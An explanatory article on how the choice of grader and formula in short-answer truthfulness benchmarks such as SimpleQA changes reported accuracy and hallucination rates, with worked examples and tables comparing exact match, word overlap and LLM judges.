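# How answer grading determines measured truthfulness and hallucination rates

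## From a model's answer to a hallucination rate

A truthfulness benchmark measures how often a language model answers factual questions truthfully. The questions usually call for a short answer, such as a name, a date or a place. The test produces an accuracy and a hallucination rate, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Both figures depend on the model, the questions and the grader, which is the component that decides whether each answer counts as correct. Changing only the grader can change both figures substantially.

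Benchmarks follow much the same steps. The makers of the benchmark store each question with a reference answer (also called the gold answer), which they treat as correct. The model under test receives the question and writes a response. The grader, which may be a few lines of code, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, then tests for answer equivalence, meaning whether the response gives the same answer to the question as the reference does, and returns a verdict. Finally, a script counts the verdicts and divides by a denominator, the choice of which affects the resulting rate considerably.

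*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a widely used OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 questions written by hired annotators. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed. A ChatGPT model with a long prompt grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it also expresses uncertainty. A response that neither fully contains nor contradicts the reference answer, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted.

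### Counting the verdicts

Write *c* for the number of correct responses, *i* for the incorrect ones and *n* for those not attempted. The basic metrics are then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*)
- attempted share = (*c* + *i*) / (*c* + *i* + *n*)
- accuracy given attempted = *c* / (*c* + *i*)
- F-score = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

Accuracy is the share of questions attempted times accuracy given attempted. The F-score, SimpleQA's headline number, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy given attempted. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model gains little by answering only the few questions it is sure of.

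Two models can have nearly the same F-score but very different error rates. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on a cleaned 1,000-question version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2. Opus attempted about a third of the questions and got 16% of the full set wrong, while Flash attempted nearly all of them and got 69% of the set wrong.

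The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a model always gains, on average, by guessing when its chance of being right is above one half. The threshold is actually lower, at half the current F-score, because an extra guess adds 1 to the denominator whether it is right or wrong and 2 to the numerator if it is right. A model scoring 28 therefore gains on average from any guess with better than a 14% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page instead reports plain accuracy because it considers that easier to interpret, though plain accuracy rewards guessing however low the chance of being right.

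### What counts as a hallucination, and out of how many

Accuracy has one accepted formula. Hallucination rate has at least three in common use:

1. Wrong over all questions, *i* / (*c* + *i* + *n*). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) takes this one, treating the error rate on SimpleQA as the rate of hallucination.
2. Wrong over attempted questions, *i* / (*c* + *i*), which is one minus accuracy given attempted. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a knowledge graph, uses a version of it: the hallucinated responses divided by all responses minus the abstentions.
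3. Everything not correct, (*i* + *n*) / (*c* + *i* + *n*), which is one minus accuracy.

If every answer that isn't correct counts as a hallucination, then "I don't know" does too. Probably few people would defend that if asked directly, but a grader with only two verdicts does it by default. Some recent work counts only certain wrong answers as hallucinations. In *HalluScore* (2026), annotators class a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model stated it confidently, and as a mere error if the model expressed doubt about it. The judge prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) classes a vague wrong answer as incorrect, and as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail. SimpleQA's grader makes no allowance for doubt, so its *i* includes hedged wrong answers that *HalluScore* would leave out. It does allow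 for vagueness. If the reference is 120k, "around 100k" counts as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

A fourth formula now appears in many model announcements. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses not graded correct. These include wrong answers, questions not attempted, and "partially correct" answers, which are accurate but not specific enough. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests the memory of medical assistants, uses nearly the same ratio. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one, so it can be very high even for a model that is usually right.

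In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Since 32.8% of the answers were not correct, 72.6% of that share is 23.8% of all questions, or 25.5% of those attempted. Depending on the formula, the same responses therefore give a hallucination rate of 23.8%, 25.5%, 32.8% or 72.6%. The announcement describes the 72.6% slightly inaccurately, as the share of missed questions on which the model attempted a response. By the published attempt rate, that share would be about 80%. The difference comes from partially correct answers, which make up about 2.4% of the total.

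This rate is easy to misread. A news item, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, describes it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of total answers. Under the actual formula, the model was wrong on about 40% of the questions. Low rates are just as easy to misread. The lowest rate on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, but this does not mean that 4% of its answers are false.

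### Four ways to reach a verdict

All these formulas take the verdicts as given. Four families of method are in use for producing them, or for standing in for them.

Exact match accepts a response only if it is identical to a reference answer after light normalisation, typically ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Containment accepts any response that contains the reference string. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference, the response and instructions, and returns a verdict. SimpleQA uses an LLM judge.

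Clustering by meaning takes many answers from one model to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and looks at how the answers spread over the groups. The other three methods compare an answer with a reference, whereas clustering compares a model's answers with one another. On its own, it measures only consistency, so a model that always gives the same false answer would count as perfectly consistent. Wei and colleagues ran a crude version that matched strings instead of meanings. They asked a model each question 100 times, took the most frequent answer, and found that answers given more frequently were more often right. They still needed the reference to check which answers were right.

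### Six answers about Beijing

A small example makes the differences concrete. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, discuss a benchmark question that asks what Beijing was previously known as. The reference answer is "Peking". Suppose a test run yields these six responses:

- "Peking"
- "The city's previous name was Peking."
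- "Jicheng"
- "Not Peking but Nanjing"
- "Peking or Nanjing"
- "I'm not sure"

"Jicheng" is correct because a walled city of that name stood on the site about three thousand years ago. Kamalloo and colleagues chose the question because the reference list omits this answer. Nanjing was also a name for the city, under the Liao dynasty, but "Not Peking but Nanjing" is wrong because it denies Peking. SimpleQA tried to exclude such questions by requiring a single indisputable answer, a requirement this question would have failed.

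Exact match accepts the first response and rejects the other five. Containment accepts the four responses that contain "Peking", including the one that says the answer is not Peking. An LLM judge that follows the instructions of Haas and colleagues allows a response to mention several candidates, but marks it as not attempted if it never commits to one. This judge accepts the first two responses, marks "Not Peking but Nanjing" wrong, and marks both "Peking or Nanjing" and "I'm not sure" as not attempted. It could accept or reject "Jicheng". The reference alone gives no reason to accept that answer, so the verdict depends on whether the judge can draw on the relevant Chinese history and whether its instructions allow it to.

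| Grader | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong over all | Wrong over attempted | Everything not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 5 | 0 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Containment | 4 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Judge, accepts "Jicheng" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| Judge, rejects "Jicheng" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |

The hallucination rate for these six responses runs from 17% to 83%. For the two string rules the three definitions coincide, because a string rule has no way to say "not attempted" unless someone bolts on a separate refusal detector. (The AA-Omniscience formula would give both of them 100%, as it must for any grader without that third verdict, so long as one response fails.)

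Containment and the stricter judge both give a hallucination rate of 33% of all questions, but only by coincidence. Containment counts two answers as wrong: "Jicheng", which is true, and "I'm not sure", which is a refusal. The judge counts "Jicheng" and "Not Peking but Nanjing" as wrong, so equal rates are weak evidence that two graders treat answers the same way.

A single borderline verdict also changes the scores a lot in a test this small. Accepting "Jicheng" raises the model's accuracy, as graded by the judge, from 33% to 50% and its F-score from 40 to 60. The wording of the instructions can have a similar effect. SimpleQA's original prompt gives an uncommitted either-or answer as an example of an incorrect response. Under that rule, "Peking or Nanjing" would become wrong. With "Jicheng" accepted, the share of all questions answered wrongly would then double from 17% to 33%, while accuracy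 would stay at 50%.

### How grader errors enter the score

A grader can fail in two directions. A false accept is a wrong answer that it marks correct, and a false reject is a right answer that it marks wrong. The false-reject rate is the share of right answers that the grader turns down. The false-accept rate is the share of all the other responses that it lets through. (For this purpose a refusal belongs with the others, since it does not supply the right answer.) The two rates fix the relation between the accuracy that a test reports and the accuracy that the model has:

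measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × false-accept rate

The first term is the share of responses that are right and accepted by the grader, and the second is the share that are wrong but accepted. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) both give this identity for LLM judges, but it holds for any grader because it only adds up accepted answers. In the Beijing example, three of the six responses are right, so true accuracy is 1/2. Containment accepts two of the three right answers and two of the three wrong ones, so the identity gives 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, which matches the four out of six in the table. Exact match accepts one of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, which gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

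The same grader can inflate one model's score and deflate another's. Lee and colleagues consider a judge with a false-accept rate of 30% and a false-reject rate of 10%. Its errors cancel out for a model with a true accuracy of 75%, but less accurate models score too high and more accurate ones too low. A model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 54% and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%, which shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 30.

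The shrinkage factor is one minus the sum of the two error rates, here 0.6. It applies to every comparison between models as long as the grader's error rates are the same for each model, which is not a safe assumption. Fiedler had the model Gemma 4 31B judge answers to biology questions and estimated the factor at 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Anyone who knows both error rates can also invert the identity to correct a reported score, though a factor of 0.18 leaves little signal to recover.

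The identity applies to accuracy, and therefore to "everything not correct", but when refusals get a separate grade, the hallucination rate has another source of error. If a grader confuses wrong answers with unattempted ones, the hallucination rate changes even though accuracy does not, as in the "Peking or Nanjing" example above.

Small grader error rates matter more as models improve. In a final check on SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, then read all 56 answers that the grader marked wrong. Fifteen were false rejects, which raised the measured error rate from 4.1% to 5.6%, even though the grader's false-reject rate was only about 1.6% if it made no false accepts. Another 28 were marked wrong because of defects in the benchmark, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that disagree. The annotator had actually made a mistake in only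 the remaining 13, fewer than a quarter of the answers marked wrong.

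## Writing the rule for what counts as the same answer

Suppose a benchmark stores "August 4, 1961" as Barack Obama's date of birth and a model answers "1961". Whether that is right depends on what the score is for, so a more accurate grader can't settle it. Someone has to decide, preferably before choosing a grader, or the result will depend on which grader is used. Exact match would reject the year. GPT-4 might well accept it, since *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 treated "2018" as equivalent to "March 25, 2018" for a question that called for a specific date.

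Human graders also disagree about which answers to accept. When Voorhees and Tice (2000) had several assessors judge the same answers in an early evaluation of question-answering systems, the assessors had legitimate differences of opinion even about short factual answers. The systems' eventual users will presumably differ in the same way.

### A definition that runs in one direction

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, give a definition to start from. A response can stand in for the reference answer if it meets two conditions, given the question and the passage that contains the answers:

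1. It contains at least all the relevant information in the reference.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous detail.

Whether two answers count as the same can depend on which one is the reference, so a grader must be told which one that is. One question asks which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans, and the reference is "HIV/AIDS". Raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", which adds relevant information. If that longer answer were the reference, "HIV/AIDS" would fail because it leaves out half of it.

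Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks what types of teachers are retiring. Occasionally it depends on the passage too, as when "Queen Bees" matches "women" only because Nikola Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor for women.

Bulian and colleagues had raters apply the definition to model answers that did not exactly match the reference, and the raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. When several people rated the same pair, they all agreed more than 88% of the time. So people can apply the definition fairly consistently, at least when they can see the passage. But the definition relies heavily on the words "relevant", "misleading" and "excessive", and a benchmark needs more specific rules for cases that depend on how those words are interpreted.

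### Borrowing from quiz contests

Quiz organisers have had to write such rules for decades, because players complain about inconsistent rulings. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, adapted seven rules from three sources: NAQT, a company that runs quiz tournaments, the game show *Jeopardy!*, and a research competition called EfficientQA. They dropped rules that make little sense for machines, such as those on pronunciation and the order of names. These are the rules, with their own examples:

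| Rule | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Widely recognised aliases count | "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew" | "Department of Mobile Vehicles" for "DMV" |
| Numbers and dates must be exact unless the question allows an approximation | "1945" for "Sep 2, 1945", when the question asks for the year | "18 feet" for "16-20 feet" |
| Less detail is fine if the essentials remain | "Alexander Fleming" for "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" | "The Late Show" for "The Late Late Show with James Corden" |
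| More detail is fine if it contradicts nothing | "August 3, 2009" for "2009" | "beetle and formicidae" for "beetle" |
| Meaning counts, not shared words | "Solar energy from sun" for "Solar radiation from sun" | "group B" for "group A" |
| Irrelevant or inaccurate answers fail | | "formation of the Premier League" for "first Super Bowl" |
| Correct answers missing from the list count | "2022" for "2015, 2017", as years when the Golden State Warriors won the NBA title | |

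NAQT's *Correctness Guidelines* (2025) treat accuracy and precision as separate criteria, and allow a quiz moderator to prompt a player whose answer is correct but imprecise. A player who says "Harrison" for William Henry Harrison gets a chance to say which Harrison. Most benchmarks grade a single response, with no chance to clarify, so their makers have to decide whether each such answer passes, fails or gets a separate grade.

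### Aliases and spelling

Even the rules for names conflict. NAQT generally accepts a surname alone but not a given name alone, with exceptions for people like Galileo. SimpleQA's grader prompt accepts "Michelle" as the name of Obama's wife because the surname can be presumed. The two are closer on spelling. SimpleQA's prompt accepts "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung", and NAQT accepts a typo in a typed answer unless it suggests a different answer. If the answer is the Edmonton Oilers, NAQT accepts "Edmonton Oi" but not "Edmonton Fla", because the player might have been typing "Flames".

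Alias lists can automate some of this. Li and colleagues added aliases from Wikipedia to both references and responses, which raised the exact-match accuracy of one model, Flan-T5 xl, from 60.4% to 64.8% on the HotpotQA benchmark. But the aliases apply regardless of the question. The lists treat Cupid and Eros as the same answer, even though Cupid is wrong under NAQT's rules when the question specifies a Greek god.

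Leniency about names and typos is the better default for a test of factual knowledge, since someone who misspells a name usually still knows who the person is. Strict grading is better when the exact string matters, as in filling a database field or testing terminology.

### Level of detail

Published rules contradict each other on how specific an answer must be. Under the quiz rules, an answer must be as specific as the reference. If the

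 question is where the Eiffel Tower is, "Europe" is wrong when the reference is "France" but acceptable when the reference is "Europe". Li and colleagues apply the same rule to dates, so their grader marks "2021" wrong as the answer to when Joe Biden became president if the reference is "Jan 20, 2021".

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, count a true but coarse answer as correct. Their scheme, GRANOLA, replaces the single reference with an ordered list from fine to coarse. For the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. Each response gets two scores:

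- accuracy = 1 if the response matches any level, otherwise 0
- informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1)), where *i* is the finest level it matches, or 0 if it matches none

The parameter λ controls how quickly credit falls as answers become less specific. If λ is 0.69, each step halves the credit, so "Westcliff-on-Sea" earns 1, "Essex" 0.5 and "England" 0.25.

Yona and colleagues listed correct answers at several levels of detail for 12,452 questions, then graded two PaLM 2 models against both the original reference and the full list. With ordinary decoding, using the full list raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models tended to give a specific answer even when it was wrong. The gain was nearly 20 points with a method that samples several answers and reports what they have in common, which makes the response less specific when the samples disagree. For example, if the sampled birthdays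 for one person are three different days in 1958, the method answers "1958". About 20% of the smaller model's responses with this method were coarse but correct, and grading against the original reference alone would have marked them wrong.

Accepting coarse answers makes it easier to score by guessing. A model can answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. Generated lists of accepted answers can also be too lenient. One included "a music label" as an answer to which music label represents a certain singer. Reporting informativeness next to accuracy helps, but it does not separate knowledge from lucky guesses.

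The lenient rule suits a hallucination rate, because "1961" isn't a false statement. The strict rule is right if a user needs the full date to complete a form. Benchmark makers can avoid much of the dispute by asking more specific questions. Wei and colleagues required their annotators to ask "which city" or "what year" instead of "where" or "when". Even so, Haas and colleagues later had to correct SimpleQA reference answers that were more or less precise than the question required.

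### Numeric tolerance

SimpleQA's original prompt required a number to be correct to the last significant figure in the reference. If the reference is 120k, then 124k and 115k pass because they round to 120k, and 113k fails. The tolerance therefore depends on how the question writer rounded the reference. A reference of 120k allows an error of about 4%, while 8,282 allows none. One of the prompt's own examples also contradicts the rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m.

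Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an acceptable range written into each numeric reference. They sorted 201 numeric questions as follows:

| Tolerance | Used for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Counts up to 50 and inherently exact quantities | 44% |
| About 1% | Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | 42% |
| About 5% | Larger quantities, such as national budgets | 6% |
| Excluded | Identifiers, codes and data errors | 8% |

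One question is how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and a model answered 8,333, which is 0.6% off. The original grader marked this wrong, but it falls within the new accepted range of 8,199 to 8,365. Another response put the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 at 2,111,532, which is 46 short of the reference. The original grader marked that wrong too, and it is now graded as correct.

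Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The model attempts nearly every question, so its F-score is close to its accuracy, and the gain is about 20 more correct answers. On the roughly 200 numeric questions, that raises accuracy by about 10 points with no change to the model. For comparison, GPT-5 and o3 are 0.4 points apart on the final benchmark.

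The ranges are debatable. The Edinburgh question asks for the "exact number" of visitors, yet the accepted range is more than 200,000 wide, so a model with only a rough idea of the figure would pass. But reputable sources often disagree about large quantities, and a range narrower than their disagreement would test which source a model's answer came from. Wide ranges make sense for general knowledge, while doses, account balances and identifiers need an exact match or a tolerance set by the application.

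Units need a rule as well. NIST's *Judging Guidelines*, from an early question-answering evaluation by the US standards institute, required answers to include units. NAQT assumes an answer is in the units named in the question and generally accepts equivalents, so "0.5–1.4 m" could match "50–140 cm". The NAQT rule is better for testing knowledge, as long as the question names a unit. Otherwise, a number without a unit may be impossible to grade.

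### Extra information

This decision matters more now that models give wordier answers. Li and colleagues annotated a sample of 250 answers by hand, and 52.4% were correct under the rule that allows more detail. Few people would reject a correct answer for adding a true and relevant detail, but it is harder to decide how to grade a correct answer that adds a false one.

One SimpleQA question asks who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa, then added that he served until May 1950. The original grader gave conflicting verdicts when Haas and colleagues ran it repeatedly on responses like this. In their revised prompt, they instruct the grader to consider only the direct answer and ignore the rest unless it contradicts the reference. The quiz-derived rules are stricter and do not allow any inaccurate description related to the question.

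Ignoring asides is reasonable when measuring whether a model can supply the requested fact. If asides counted, a model that gives longer answers would have more chances to fail, and the grader would have to check claims it has no reference for. But a hallucination rate computed this way leaves out some false statements that users will read. To count them, an evaluator has to check the asides separately against other sources.

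### Answers with a part missing

When the question asks for the names of Obama's children, SimpleQA's prompt marks "Malia" as incorrect, but marks a response that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other child as not attempted. The distinction makes some sense, since answering only "Malia" implies that there is only one child. Still, the model gets no credit in either case, even though it named one of the two children correctly.

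The reference can also contain more than the question asks for. If the reference for an episode is "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding", SimpleQA accepts either the number or the title. NAQT underlines the required part of each stored answer, and benchmark makers could easily do the same.

People often give incomplete answers too. Wei and colleagues attribute seven of the 13 real mistakes by SimpleQA's third annotator to incomplete answers, such as giving only the year when the question asked for month and year. All-or-nothing grading suits tasks where half an answer is useless. For a hallucination rate, a separate "partially correct" grade is better because it separates incomplete answers from false ones.

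### Facts that change

Wei and colleagues tried to keep changing facts out of SimpleQA. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season, and annotators could not simply add "as of 2023" to a question. Older benchmarks lack this protection. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) points out that nobody has systematically updated several widely used ones, although citations of two of them, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, passed 1,000 in 2024 alone. If the reference answer is outdated, a strict grader penalises a model for giving a more recent one.

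The date to use when judging an answer depends on the task. NIST judged each answer in the context of the document the system had used, so the correct answer to "Who is President of the United States?" could vary with the document. This approach suits a test of reading. An assistant that answers people's questions today should be graded on current facts, so someone has to keep updating the reference answers. Models with different training cutoffs are easiest to compare on questions that specify a date.

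### Correct answers that nobody listed

A reference list can also be incomplete from the start. A *Jeopardy!* clue asked for the capital about which the anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote a 19th-century entry. The reference answer was Moscow, but an expert panel later accepted Saint Petersburg, which was Russia's capital until 1918. All the automatic graders Li and colleagues tested disagreed with the panel.

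Model responses sometimes show that a list of expected answers is missing valid ones. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about English and Kiswahili, using three LLM judges that each gave a verdict and a written justification. The judges were instructed to allow differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing, but never synonyms. During development, the team noticed that many models consistently gave a valid synonym that was not on the list. A Kiswahili-speaking expert also edited 10 of 138 items, mainly to add valid answers.

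The three judges were unanimous on 97% of the Kiswahili short answers, but their agreement would not have exposed the problem. Judges who apply the same strict rule to the same incomplete list will all reject the same correct answer.

A closed list makes results reproducible and stops the grader from accepting plausible falsehoods on its own judgment. This is useful for tracking one model over time, as long as its phrasing doesn't change much. But a closed list understates accuracy and can favour models that phrase answers the way the question writer did. An open rule, like the last of the seven quiz rules, gives a fairer estimate of how often a model is wrong, but the grader needs to know the subject. A workable compromise is to collect rejected answers that several models share, have a person check them (since models also share misconceptions), add the valid ones to the list and regrade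 every model.

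## Exact match and word overlap

The easiest way to apply an equivalence rule is to compare strings. The usual string rules come from extractive reading comprehension tests, in which a system answers questions by copying words from a passage. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) published 107,785 such questions about Wikipedia articles and scored the answers by exact match and token F1. They saw easier grading as an advantage of copied answers over free ones. Still, people's answers scored only 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1 when compared with other people's. Presumably some of them had misread the passage, while others had just copied slightly more or fewer words than the person who supplied the reference.

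The same measures then spread to tests without a passage. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, list ten short-answer datasets for open-domain question answering, where the system has to find or remember the answer itself. Six of the ten use both exact match and F1, and two more use F1. Most of the problems with these measures arise because they were designed for text copied from a passage but are now used to grade sentences that a model composes.

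### Normalisation

Most scripts clean up the response and the reference in the same way before comparing them. The code in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains AI research agents, is typical. It takes four steps, in this order:

1. Convert everything to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Collapse repeated spaces and trim the ends.

Lowercasing and removing punctuation and articles turns "The Beatles." into "beatles", as intended. But these steps can also delete information that matters. Removing punctuation turns "1.5" into "15", and both "$5" and "5%" into "5". *IndoNutriQA* (2026), an Indonesian benchmark on clinical nutrition, points out that removing articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". Of its 911 reference answers, 67 contain a standalone "a". Such deletions can make exact match accept wrong answers, which is easy to overlook because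 exact match has a reputation for being too strict.

Normalisation also fails to remove some differences that don't matter. Kamalloo and colleagues found correct answers that were marked wrong because of differences like "s-block" versus "s block". The script deletes the hyphen without adding a space, so it compares "sblock" with "s block". In *Quasar* (2017), a pair of datasets with trivia and software questions, human testers lost credit for typing "0" when the reference was "zero".

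Two papers can also report exact match on the same dataset under slightly different rules. *FlowSteer* (2026) keeps hyphens inside compound words, so "co-founder" would not match "cofounder", while the more common code treats them as identical.

### Exact match

Write *n*( ) for the normalisation. The score of a response *y* is then:

- exact match = 1 if *n*(*y*) = *n*(*g*) for at least one reference *g*, otherwise 0

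The benchmark score is the average over all questions. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) gives an example from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that adds unanswerable questions. The passage mentions a route-planning problem about Milan, and the question asks for an example of such a problem. The three reference answers are all cut from the same phrase in the passage, and the shortest is "round trip through all sites in Milan". A model that answers "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is right but scores 0 on exact match. Listing three references doesn't help, because they differ only in where the annotators started and stopped copying.

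### Token F1

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. After normalisation, let *m* be the number of words in the response, *r* the number in the reference, and *s* the number they share, counting a repeated word only as often as it occurs in both. Then:

- precision = *s* / *m*
- recall = *s* / *r*
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*s* / (*m* + *r*)

If a question has several references, the highest score counts. The Milan answer has 13 words and shares 8 of them with the closest reference, which has 15, so its F1 is (2 × 8)/(13 + 15), or 0.57.

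An average F1 score measures word overlap, not the share of answers that are correct, so subtracting it from 100 doesn't give an error rate. An average of 57 could mean that 57% of the answers scored 100 and the rest scored 0, or that every answer scored about 57 because its wording partly matched the reference answer.

F1 also falls as an answer gets longer. If a response contains the whole reference, *s* equals *r* and the formula becomes 2*r* / (*m* + *r*). *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) gives two correct answers to the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*: "Charles Darwin." and "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859." With the first as the reference, the second has 13 words after normalisation and scores 4/15, or 0.27, while the wrong answer "Charles Dickens" would score 0.5.

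A correct answer can also share no words with the reference. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" for "Poland", which scores 0.

### ROUGE-L with a threshold

ROUGE-L takes word order into account. It replaces *s* with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Calling that length *L*:

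- ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *r*)

"Argentina beat France" and "France beat Argentina" have a token F1 of 1. Their longest common subsequence is one word, so their ROUGE-L is 1/3.

Grading a response as correct or incorrect from its overlap score requires a threshold. One popular rule counts a response as correct if its ROUGE-L is above 0.3, which would accept the reversed football result. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) traces this rule to a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar. *SAFER* (2025) still uses 0.3 by default, and *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) describes 0.3 to 0.5 as the common range.

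The six answers about Beijing's former name, with "Peking" as the reference, come out like this:

| Response | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Verdict at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Peking" | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Correct |
| "The city's previous name was Peking." | 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 | Wrong |
| "Jicheng" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| "Not Peking but Nanjing" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Correct |
| "Peking or Nanjing" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Correct |
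| "I'm not sure" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

The second row has two different scores because ROUGE-L keeps articles. The threshold gives an accuracy of 50%, which happens to match the true figure even though four of the six verdicts are wrong. It accepts a denial of the right answer but rejects a plain sentence that states the answer, because that sentence is two words longer than the denial. With a one-word reference, any response of six or more words falls below the 0.3 threshold, even if it is correct.

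A higher ROUGE-L threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) reports a hand check of answers that a small model, OPT-2.7B, gave on three datasets. The check covered 200 answers per dataset, all with a ROUGE-L strictly between 0 and 1, since only those depend on the threshold. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, 160 of the 200 were wrong, and a threshold of 0.3 accepted 141 of these. A threshold of 0.7 accepted only two of them, but 13% of the answers it rejected were right. On SQuAD, 24% of the answers rejected at 0.7 were right.

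The paper uses a threshold of 0.7 because it focuses on applications where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. One of its examples of a wrong answer, "George H W Bush" as director of the CIA where the reference is "George Bush", scores 0.67.

No single threshold can suit every test, because the score depends on the length of the references and of the model's answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* gives this as a reason for switching to an LLM judge. Researchers still use the 0.3 rule mainly to label answers for testing hallucination detectors.

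### One model, error rates from 23% to 87%

Kamalloo and colleagues measured how string-matching rules affect a whole set of results. They ran 12 systems on 301 random questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of real Google queries with short reference answers. Ten of the systems search Wikipedia before answering. The other two are both InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, answering from memory. In the "zero-shot" run, the prompt contained only the question. In the "few-shot" run, 64 sample questions with their answers came first.

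The 12 systems produced 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the paper's authors judged every pair without knowing which system had given the answer or whether it was a stored reference answer, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), mostly on ambiguous, list-style or time-dependent questions, and a third person settled the disagreements.

Kamalloo and colleagues compared these verdicts with exact match and with three automatic graders. One was BEM, a classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on their equivalence ratings. The other two were InstructGPT and GPT-4 as LLM judges. Zero-shot InstructGPT had an accuracy of 12.6% by exact match, 63.5% by BEM, 77.1% by the InstructGPT judge and 71.4% by people. As error rates, with four other systems for comparison:

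| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT judge | GPT-4 judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 87.4% | 36.5% | 22.9% | 31.2% | 28.6% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 66.1% | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.2% | 24.2% |
| EMDR² | 46.8% | 35.5% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 26.9% |
| FiD-KD | 49.2% | 34.2% | 29.6% | 30.6% | 26.9% |
| DPR | 54.1% | 47.5% | 44.9% | 43.5% | 41.2% |

Exact match roughly triples the error rate of zero-shot InstructGPT compared with human judgement, but adds only 13 points for DPR, which copies its answers out of passages as SQuAD systems did. Giving InstructGPT 64 sample answers cut its error rate by 21 points under exact match but only about 4 under human judgement, so the model probably learned mostly to answer briefly.

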